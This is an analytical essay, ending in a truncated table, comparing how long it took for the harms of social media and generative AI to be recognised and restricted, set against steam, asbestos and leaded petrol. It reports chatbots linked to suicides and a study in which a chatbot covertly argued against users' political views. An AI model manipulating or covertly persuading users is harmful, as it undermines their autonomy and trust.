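The first warnings were about privacy. In 2005 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program that downloaded more than 70,000 Facebook profiles from four universities. In September 2006 Facebook began showing its members a running list of what their friends were doing on the site, and hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups within days.

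More serious misuse took longer to come to light. In 2013 and 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data on up to 87 million people, including the friends of those who took it, and its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the American government a $5 billion penalty. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about the affair, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* (2026). The next month a judge ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay $25 billion, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported.

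Bullying caused acute harm that was easier to trace. In October 2006 Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after a boy she had met on MySpace turned on her. The boy was fictitious, and an adult neighbour had helped to invent him. Missouri extended its harassment law to electronic messages in 2008.

An American law older than the social networks has, since 2000, required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting their minimum age at 13 and accepting whatever age children gave.

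### Teenage depression

In 2010, 8 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode, according to the federal government's annual survey. By 2019, 15.7 per cent did, and the rise was steepest among girls. The American Academy of Pediatrics had warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, with little evidence. The debate became prominent in 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge pointed out that the rise had begun around 2012, as smartphone ownership reached half of Americans.

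*The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, makes the fullest case that social media causes teenagers serious harm. Haidt argues that between 2010 and 2015 teenagers gave up sleep and time with friends for their phones, and that social media hurt girls most because it invites them to compare their looks and popularity with other people's. He cites similar rises in distress in Britain, Canada and Australia. Haidt and Twenge also say that averages across all teenagers and all screen time hide the harm. Among girls, they find a correlation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 between heavy social media use and poor mental health.

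Internal documents from Meta seemed to support claims that Instagram harmed teenagers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other problems more girls said Instagram helped than hurt. The research was weak evidence that Instagram caused harm, because Meta's staff had mostly asked teenagers what they thought had affected them. But it showed that Meta had information about the risks that outside scientists and parents lacked, as the asbestos industry had when it kept its mouse studies unpublished.

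In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. It cited a study of about 6,600 American adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. Murthy acknowledged that many young people found support and friendship online. He said there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for children, though he did not claim that science had proved large-scale harm. Joseph Aub had taken a similar position on leaded petrol in 1925.

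### Facebook arrives at college

The strongest causal evidence comes from Facebook's first two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found out when each of several hundred American colleges got access to the site and matched those dates to a national survey of student health that began before Facebook existed.

Their method compares changes in mental health instead of levels. Suppose students' mental health worsened by 0.10 standard deviations at colleges that had just got Facebook, and by 0.02 over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. The second figure is an estimate of the change that would have happened without Facebook, so Facebook's effect would be 0.08. This is valid only if mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. There is reason to doubt that, because Facebook reached selective colleges first,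 but the two groups' mental health had been moving in parallel before it arrived.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical effect of losing a job. The number of students reporting severe depression rose by 7 per cent, and the number reporting an anxiety disorder by 20 per cent. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The effects were larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus, which fits Haidt's explanation.

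An effect of 0.085 would move a typical student only from the 50th to the 53rd percentile of distress. As with lead and IQ, a small average shift has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. If 10 per cent of students were above the threshold for some disorder, the shift would raise that share to about 11.6 per cent.

The study's main limitation is the age of its data. In 2005, Facebook had no "like" button or video feed, students used it on computers, and Instagram did not exist. The subjects were also undergraduates, while the dispute is mainly about younger teenagers. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that the effect could explain about a quarter of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, but this assumes that later platforms affected people much as early Facebook did.

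### The case for small effects

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,000 British and American adolescents. The results of such analyses depend on which questions researchers count as measuring "wellbeing" or "technology use" and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran theirs in thousands of defensible ways. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with wellbeing.

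Later work by Orben, Przybylski and others was more mixed. Among about 17,000 young people in Britain, heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use afterwards, so it accounts for some of the correlation.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* that studies following children over time more often find that distress leads teenagers to social media than the reverse. She also pointed to other causes of distress in the United States, including guns, poverty and discrimination, and worries that blaming phones will divert money from treatment. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed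 adolescents' health at the population level.

Few on either side deny that social media has hurt some individuals. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts about depression, self-harm or suicide. Scientists disagree about how common such harm is and whether it explains the national trend.

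### Why the data cannot settle it

The effects of smartphones, social media, changes in schooling and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis are hard to separate in a national trend, because all of them reached American teenagers within a few years of each other. Doctors also began screening more girls for depression after 2011, and hospitals changed how they coded self-harm in 2015, which raised some official counts, but those changes cannot explain the rise in anonymous surveys. The recent decline complicates Haidt and Twenge's argument that social media harmed teenagers' mental health. The share of adolescents who had a major depressive episode peaked at about 21 per cent in 2021 and fell to about 15 per cent by 2024, while most teenagers kept using social media. The pandemic may have caused much of that peak.

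Most surveys also rely on people's own estimates of how long they spend online. When researchers compared such estimates with phone logs, the correlation was only about 0.38. If the errors are random, they shrink any true correlation to about 38% of its size, so Orben and Przybylski's 0.06 could reflect a true correlation of about 0.16. But if depressed people overestimate their use, the surveys will exaggerate the relationship.

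Experiments avoid both problems but have others. Volunteers know whether they have quit, so their expectations can affect how they say they feel. Most volunteers are adults, and a few weeks away cannot undo the effects of years of use. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, in which about 35,000 people left Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six. Six weeks away produced small but real improvements in emotional wellbeing, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

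Haidt has an explanation for the small results. His newsletter, After Babel, imagines a 12-year-old girl who joins Instagram in 2011 when none of her friends use it, and then considers 2015, when most girls do. Invented scores for distress show why the difference matters:

| | Girl who uses Instagram | Girl who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, almost nobody else uses it | 12 | 10 |
| 2015, almost everybody else uses it | 15 | 15 |

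In 2015, girls who use Instagram are no worse off than girls who don't, because those who stay off it are left out. A survey would find no correlation, and paying one girl to quit would not help her. Yet the whole class has gone from 10 to 15. Students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, which suggests that something like this happens.

The argument has the same weakness as the hidden assets in the productivity J-curve, because it allows for a large harm no matter how many studies find small ones. It can be tested only with a change that affects whole groups at once, such as Facebook's arrival at colleges. The effect there was larger than in the 2020 experiment but still modest. A national age limit could be a better test if most children obey it.

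### Australia's age limit

In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for holding social media accounts. The idea had gained momentum earlier that year, after the wife of South Australia's premier read Haidt's book and urged him to act. In October, more than 140 academics and organisations signed an open letter calling a ban too blunt. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts but does not punish children or parents. Fines run up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double them, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

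*Early days, early insights* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is the first official evaluation. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

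Most children who kept accounts did so easily. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18 per cent said it had got their age wrong, and 37 per cent had listed themselves as 16 or older. Fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out (36 per cent, down from 43), but the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

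Other surveys also found little change in use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents and found more than 85 per cent of under-16s still on restricted platforms after three months. A smaller study, described in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), compared 14- and 15-year-olds in February 2024 and July 2026. Of the 136 in the second group, 105 had kept or opened an account since the law began, and daily use was similar to the first group's.

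Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 accounts in the first year of Australia's ban, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That number is hard to interpret because, by eSafety's survey, only about a million of Australia's roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15 had an account on any restricted platform. Many of the removals must therefore be second accounts or accounts that children opened after losing earlier ones.

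eSafety found little change in children's wellbeing, but its survey could hardly have found any. If leaving social media improves wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment, and only 4.4 per cent of children left, the average gain would be 0.004. A survey of 1,000 children can reliably detect a change of only about 0.1, roughly 25 times larger. The result shows that the law has barely changed what children do. It does not show whether staying off social media would help them. The evaluation will run for two years, and better enforcement would make its later surveys more informative.

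Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar limits. Since July 2025, Britain has also required platforms to keep children from seeing material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Several American states have passed age or parental-consent laws since 2023, and judges have blocked some of them on free-speech grounds. The message board Reddit has brought a similar challenge against Australia's law, and the country's highest court heard the case in November 2026.

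### The American trials

In the United States, courts have done more than legislatures. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law thousands of times by misleading people about the dangers to children, and imposed a $375 million penalty. In August, the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

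The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that their designs had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July both companies appealed, as NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers use to estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

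Meta then faced a federal trial in Oakland, California, over claims by dozens of states that it had designed its apps to hook children, misled the public and collected data from under-13s. It settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week. Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The agreement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied wrongdoing, and as of late August the deal still needed the judge's approval. The guaranteed $12 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's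 2025 revenue, so the time limits may cost Meta more than the payments.

Most later cases have also ended in settlements. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. In the autumn, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with two teenagers whose cases were due to go before the same Los Angeles jury. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026) quotes lawyers who think the companies are avoiding juries even in cases they might win because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that the settlements defeat the purpose of test cases, which was to sample what juries would decide.

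The verdicts add little to the scientific evidence. The Los Angeles jury judged the history of one woman, K.G.M., who could have been harmed even if the average effect on teenagers were zero. The states' claims were largely about what Meta had told the public and whose data it had collected, which a court can decide without knowing why teenage depression rose.

### Law before agreement

| Harm | Credible warning | First documented injury | Accepted evidence | First binding restriction |
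|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | 2005 | By 2014 | 2018 | 2000 (US, under-13s) |
| Bullying | Early 2000s | 2006 | 2010s | 2008 (Missouri) |
| Teenage depression | 2011 | 2017 | None yet | 2025 (Britain, Australia) |

Governments restricted children's use of social media while scientists still disagreed about the size of the harm, so there is no agreed date from which to measure the action lag for depression. The American ban on CFC sprays also came early, but the theory behind it had firmer support. Britain, by contrast, banned asbestos decades after experts had agreed on the danger.

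Politics explains part of the difference. Asbestos firms employed voters, and builders had come to depend on their products. A social media age limit mostly burdens foreign companies and people too young to vote, and about two-thirds of Australian parents at least somewhat supported it. Parents could also see an unhappy child with a phone, whereas asbestos workers fell ill decades after exposure. Parents can't tell from this whether the phone use caused the unhappiness or the reverse, but seeing both creates political pressure that rising mortality statistics do not.

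Australia's age limit for social media took effect before scientists agreed on the harms, but 19 years after Facebook opened to the public, when 86 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 were already using social media. In 2006 a regulator could have required age checks from a few young companies with little to lose. By 2025 the platforms had to find and remove accounts that children wanted to keep, and three months after the limit took effect most of those children still had one.

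## Generative AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. Researchers can already date the first gains and injuries, but they cannot yet date several later milestones.

The first measured gain came before ChatGPT. Around the end of 2020, an American software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant, based on an older OpenAI model, that suggested replies. Staff solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices gained 30 per cent or more, while the most skilled gained almost nothing, according to the economist Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence.

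### Gains on single tasks

In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Each had to work out what was going wrong in a business and write a reply, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant raised less educated people's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and more educated people's by 0.83, which closed three-quarters of the gap between them.

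Other trials found less consistent gains. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject. Those with AI did better on average, but people who were poor at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small test in which a coding agent did not help robotics engineers finish more tasks or work faster. The agent did worst on the tasks where the researchers had expected most from it, partly because the engineers had little practice with agents.

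The best-known negative result is already out of date. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 and estimates that programmers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more (METR, 2026). For 47 new recruits the estimate was 4 per cent less.

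METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

Trials also measure only part of what an employer wants. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured time per task, four counted the changes programmers saved, and one counted lines of code. A programmer can improve on all of these without writing more useful software.

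### What firms report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

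Employers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year, which is about what steam added to British growth at its peak. They also expected to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, whereas American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

These answers may already be out of date. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Executives may also misjudge the effect, as METR's programmers did. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of American firms that executives perceived larger gains than their firms' revenues showed. Imas's review puts the measured gains for 2025 at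 about 0.8 per cent in finance and skilled services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

Small or negative early effects fit the productivity J-curve, in which gains first look smaller than they are. The best evidence on AI in factories comes from Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that total factor productivity was 1.33 per cent lower in plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher. A second method, which isolates plants on the margin of adopting AI, gave a loss of about 44 per cent, but the team does not regard that as typical.

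Plants that adopted AI early later grew faster than other plants, but this comparison probably overstates AI's benefits because it covers only plants that survived. The adopters' losses were partly real, whereas the J-curve for computers came from assets that statisticians did not count. Half-finished goods piled up, and older plants dropped management routines that had worked, which explains about half of the older plants' losses.

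These surveys predate ChatGPT and cover tools such as cameras that detect faulty products. A law firm that buys a chatbot has no production line to disrupt, so its early losses may be smaller, though it would still have to decide who checks the chatbot's work.

### The national figures

American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, according to an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) by Chad Syverson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve. The faster growth began months before ChatGPT's release, when firms were still investing little in AI, so AI is unlikely to have started it. Workers changed jobs and founded businesses unusually often during the pandemic, which may explain part of the increase.

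Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent pickup mostly reflected earlier causes. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries by how much of their work AI could do. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but the gaps between groups had been fairly steady for years. The economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (November 2026) attributed rising productivity to strong output and slow growth in hours worked, and none mentioned AI.

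Economists disagree about whether AI's gains have begun to show. Imas concluded in March 2026, after the data were revised upward, that they had. Syverson found that industries that used more AI had larger productivity gains, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity growth sped up despite little AI use, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern.

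*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that output per worker in the information sector grew by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres.

These figures do not prove that AI caused the growth. Since 2010, the sector has grown by an average of 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 1.2 per cent for the whole economy. In the latest year, both grew at about 1.8 times those rates, so the sector sped up no more, proportionally, than the economy did. Data centres complicate the comparison because they earn a lot from AI companies while employing few people. Their growth comes from selling computing power and is weak evidence of whether AI makes its users more productive.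 The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers, and one year's growth could be unusual for other reasons.

### Why forecasts differ tenfold

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares forecasts that use nearly the same formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks AI can do × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value

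Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplied four inputs, 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 per cent, to get 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60, 50, 40 and 57 per cent and got 6.8 per cent. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying them makes the second result about ten times the first. A third team published scenarios of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent over six years.

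If Acemoglu is right, AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, half of what stationary steam engines added in Britain in 1870–1910. Economists could hardly detect a gain that small in national figures as it happened. The highest scenario would add about 2.1 points a year, which would be easy to see. How soon a national gain becomes visible therefore depends partly on its size, and AI might be useful without ever producing a visible one.

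### Gains outside the output figures

The formula leaves out discoveries. In 2026, AI settled the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. National accounts record what companies spent on this research, but a theorem has no price, and any practical use may take decades.

Free services are missing too. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. In 2025 they estimated that it had been worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, far more than those users paid. As with TikTok, the sum could partly reflect the disadvantage of being the only person to stop using it.

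According to Imas, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They estimated that the wider choice could eventually raise the value readers get from the market by 25 to 50 per cent, because readers can ignore bad books.

### Deaths after chatbot conversations

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in 1976 that even short sessions with a simple program could induce delusions in ordinary people. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October.

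Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Florida case go ahead, declining at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with several families. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, after the lawsuits and serious trouble earning money. The company said in December that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that the service would keep running.

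New York became the first American state to regulate companion chatbots in November 2025. Its law requires them to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not human. California's law took effect two months later. Both laws took effect within about three years of the first reported death linked to a chatbot, but there is still no agreed evidence on how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

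A rough calculation shows why that evidence is hard to get. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion AI users would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 2 per cent, they would cause 1,800 more deaths, but coroners could not tell which ones. Coroners also could not identify the deaths that chatbots prevented by persuading people to seek help. Individual cases can show that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person, but only comparisons between large groups can show the net effect.

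### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, are older than ChatGPT. Reddit users began swapping actresses' faces into pornography in late 2017. By 2019 a security firm had counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. Virginia had also made it a crime by then to share sexual deepfakes without consent. Newer tools removed the need for skill. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them.

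The early laws mostly punished people who shared the images and not the toolmakers, just as the American hacking law did not punish sellers of flawed software. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps targets the tools. The European Commission announced that the ban had started to apply in December 2026, eleven months after the public outcry over Grok's images. Counting from 2019, the action lag was therefore close to zero for people who shared deepfakes in Virginia and about seven years for toolmakers in Europe.

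Researchers warned in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that criminals could imitate voices. A year later fraudsters took about €220,000 from a British energy firm using what its insurer believed was a cloned voice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake.

Fraud was already illegal, so governments needed few new laws. In January 2024, automated calls to New Hampshire voters imitated President Biden's voice. Less than three weeks later, American regulators ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI voices. Nobody has a reliable total for AI fraud, because police record what criminals stole more carefully than which software they used.

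| Harm | Credible warning | First documented injury | Accepted evidence | First binding restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after chatbot use | 1976 | 2023 | None yet | 2025 (New York) |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 (Virginia) |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 2018 | 2019 | By 2024 | Existing fraud laws |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | 2023 | Unknown | Disputed | None |

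### Software flaws

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, much the same share as before.

Harm can grow even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws, because the number of flaws has grown. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws but fewer than 700 of those from 2025. However, programmers, not AI, introduced most of these flaws, and a defender who finds one can fix it before an attack.

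However, fixing flaws is slower than finding them. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Until the maintainers act, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws, so the rising total of known vulnerabilities reflects both a benefit and a risk.

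### Young workers

In 2023 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, rated writing and programming among the work most exposed to language models. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues later used American payroll records to estimate that AI had cut employment by 16 per cent among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers and after allowing for firm-wide shocks.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out changes of more than 2 per cent in pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire fewer young people than others. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and the Danish data end in 2024, so both results could be right. But American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many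 people during the pandemic. Both affected the same young programmers at about the same time.

The Federal Reserve economists think AI has had some effect on people starting their careers. Soto and colleagues add that the effect seems to come through slower hiring rather than layoffs. That makes the harm harder to document than layoffs would be, because a graduate who does not get an interview rarely learns why.

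### What incident databases count

The best-known list of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers and editors submit news articles, and the editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the world's news.

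Stanford University's annual AI Index uses the first database. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56 per cent, which implies that the figure for 2023 had grown to 149. It had grown because people kept submitting old cases. The total therefore depends on how many volunteers are looking for incidents and how interested journalists are in AI.

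ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million a year later. If total AI use grew as fast, incidents per user fell by almost half even though the number of incidents rose. Steamboat explosions similarly became more numerous but rarer per mile. The estimate for AI is crude because many incidents involve self-driving cars or face recognition rather than chatbots.

The databases also miss many harms. Most fraud victims never speak to a journalist, and deepfakes at one school may be recorded as an incident while those at many other schools are not. A harm that nobody can trace to AI cannot appear at all. The databases are therefore useful for dating the first case of an acute harm, but nearly useless for latent harms.

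### Harms that may already exist

Loss of skills is the latent harm with the most evidence. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn programming tools they didn't know, some with AI help. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those who asked the AI to explain its code scored about as well as those without AI, while those who let it do everything scored worst. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, access to a plain chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without the chatbot by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss.

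Other results are more reassuring. After Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away, the Argentine participants did no worse than the control group, and the less educated ones did slightly better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that when the customer-support assistant broke down, staff who had used it still worked faster than before they had it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions.

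These findings are compatible, because people who put in effort kept more of what they had learned. But the Argentine experiment took 21 minutes on average and tested people straight afterwards, so it cannot show what happens to a lawyer who has not drafted a contract alone for ten years. The closest evidence concerns a different kind of AI, which points out growths during colonoscopies. Experienced Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before their clinics adopted it. Some months afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of patients examined without the AI. The patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed, since the comparison was not randomised.

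Dependence is harder to define. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. METR's programmers turned down paid work because it meant working without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. They may just prefer a better tool. Their reliance becomes a harm if they can no longer do the work when the tool fails or gives a wrong answer.

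AI could also change opinions slowly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against each of 3,160 users' views of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is good evidence against a large hidden effect over two months, but weaker evidence about effects over several years or about a bias that covers many subjects. A shift of 1 point would still matter in a close election if most voters used the same chatbot.

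### Exposure before detection

ChatGPT had about 100 million users in early 2023, and AI now has more than a billion. If some harm takes four years to appear, it would just be showing up in the first 100 million people, while more than 900 million others would already have been exposed for shorter periods. By comparison, the number of British asbestos workers grew by only 14 per cent between 1921 and 1931, so a disease that took ten years to appear would have emerged when the workforce was about the same size as when exposure began.

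Generative AI has spread almost as fast at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of American adults in one survey were using it for their jobs by November 2025. It has spread quickly partly because people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own.

Mass use makes rare acute harms easier to detect. A harm that affects one user in a million each year would probably go unnoticed among 100,000 users but would produce about 1,000 cases among a billion. AI companies keep records of conversations, so they could measure exposure far better than any asbestos manufacturer. In October 2025 OpenAI used such records to estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Outside researchers cannot check these estimates without the companies' help.

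Companies replace their models every few months, so any study of the models' latent harms will describe a product that people no longer use. The companies can then say that the newer version is safer, as asbestos firms did about their cleaner factories.

Rapid adoption also leaves few unexposed people for comparison, as leaded petrol did. METR already struggles to recruit programmers who will work without AI. Researchers who want to know in 2035 whether AI has weakened a skill may have to rely on tests that people took before 2022, if such tests exist.

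## The lags compared

The table gives each date as the number of years after the technology's first commercial use. Most of the eight technologies caused both a quick harm and a slow one, and a slash separates the two dates. An asterisk marks a date that researchers dispute or that depends heavily on a definition. The table has no column for the first buyers' gains because they came in year 0 in every case.

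| Technology (year 0) | Quicker harm / slower harm | Half of users | National productivity gain | First warning | First injury | Accepted evidence | First restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (1776) | Boiler explosions / coal smoke | Unknown | 80 | 24 / −115 | 27 / unknown | 60 / 176 | 62 / 77 |
| Electric power (1880) | Shocks and fires | 39 (factories) | 40* | 1* | 1 | 1 | 4 |
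| Asbestos (1879) | Lung scarring / mesothelioma | Unknown | None visible | 19 / 81 | 20* / 81* | 51 / 85 | 53 / 94 |
| Leaded petrol (1923) | Poisoned workers / children's lower IQs | By 12 | None visible | −1 / −1* | −1 / 56 | 1 / 56* | 1 / 50 |
| CFCs (1930) | Ozone loss | Unknown | None visible | 44 | Never traced | 58 | 45 |
| Computers (1951) | Break-ins / lost routine jobs | 46 | 44 | 21 / −1 | 32 / unknown | 37 / 52* | 22 / none |
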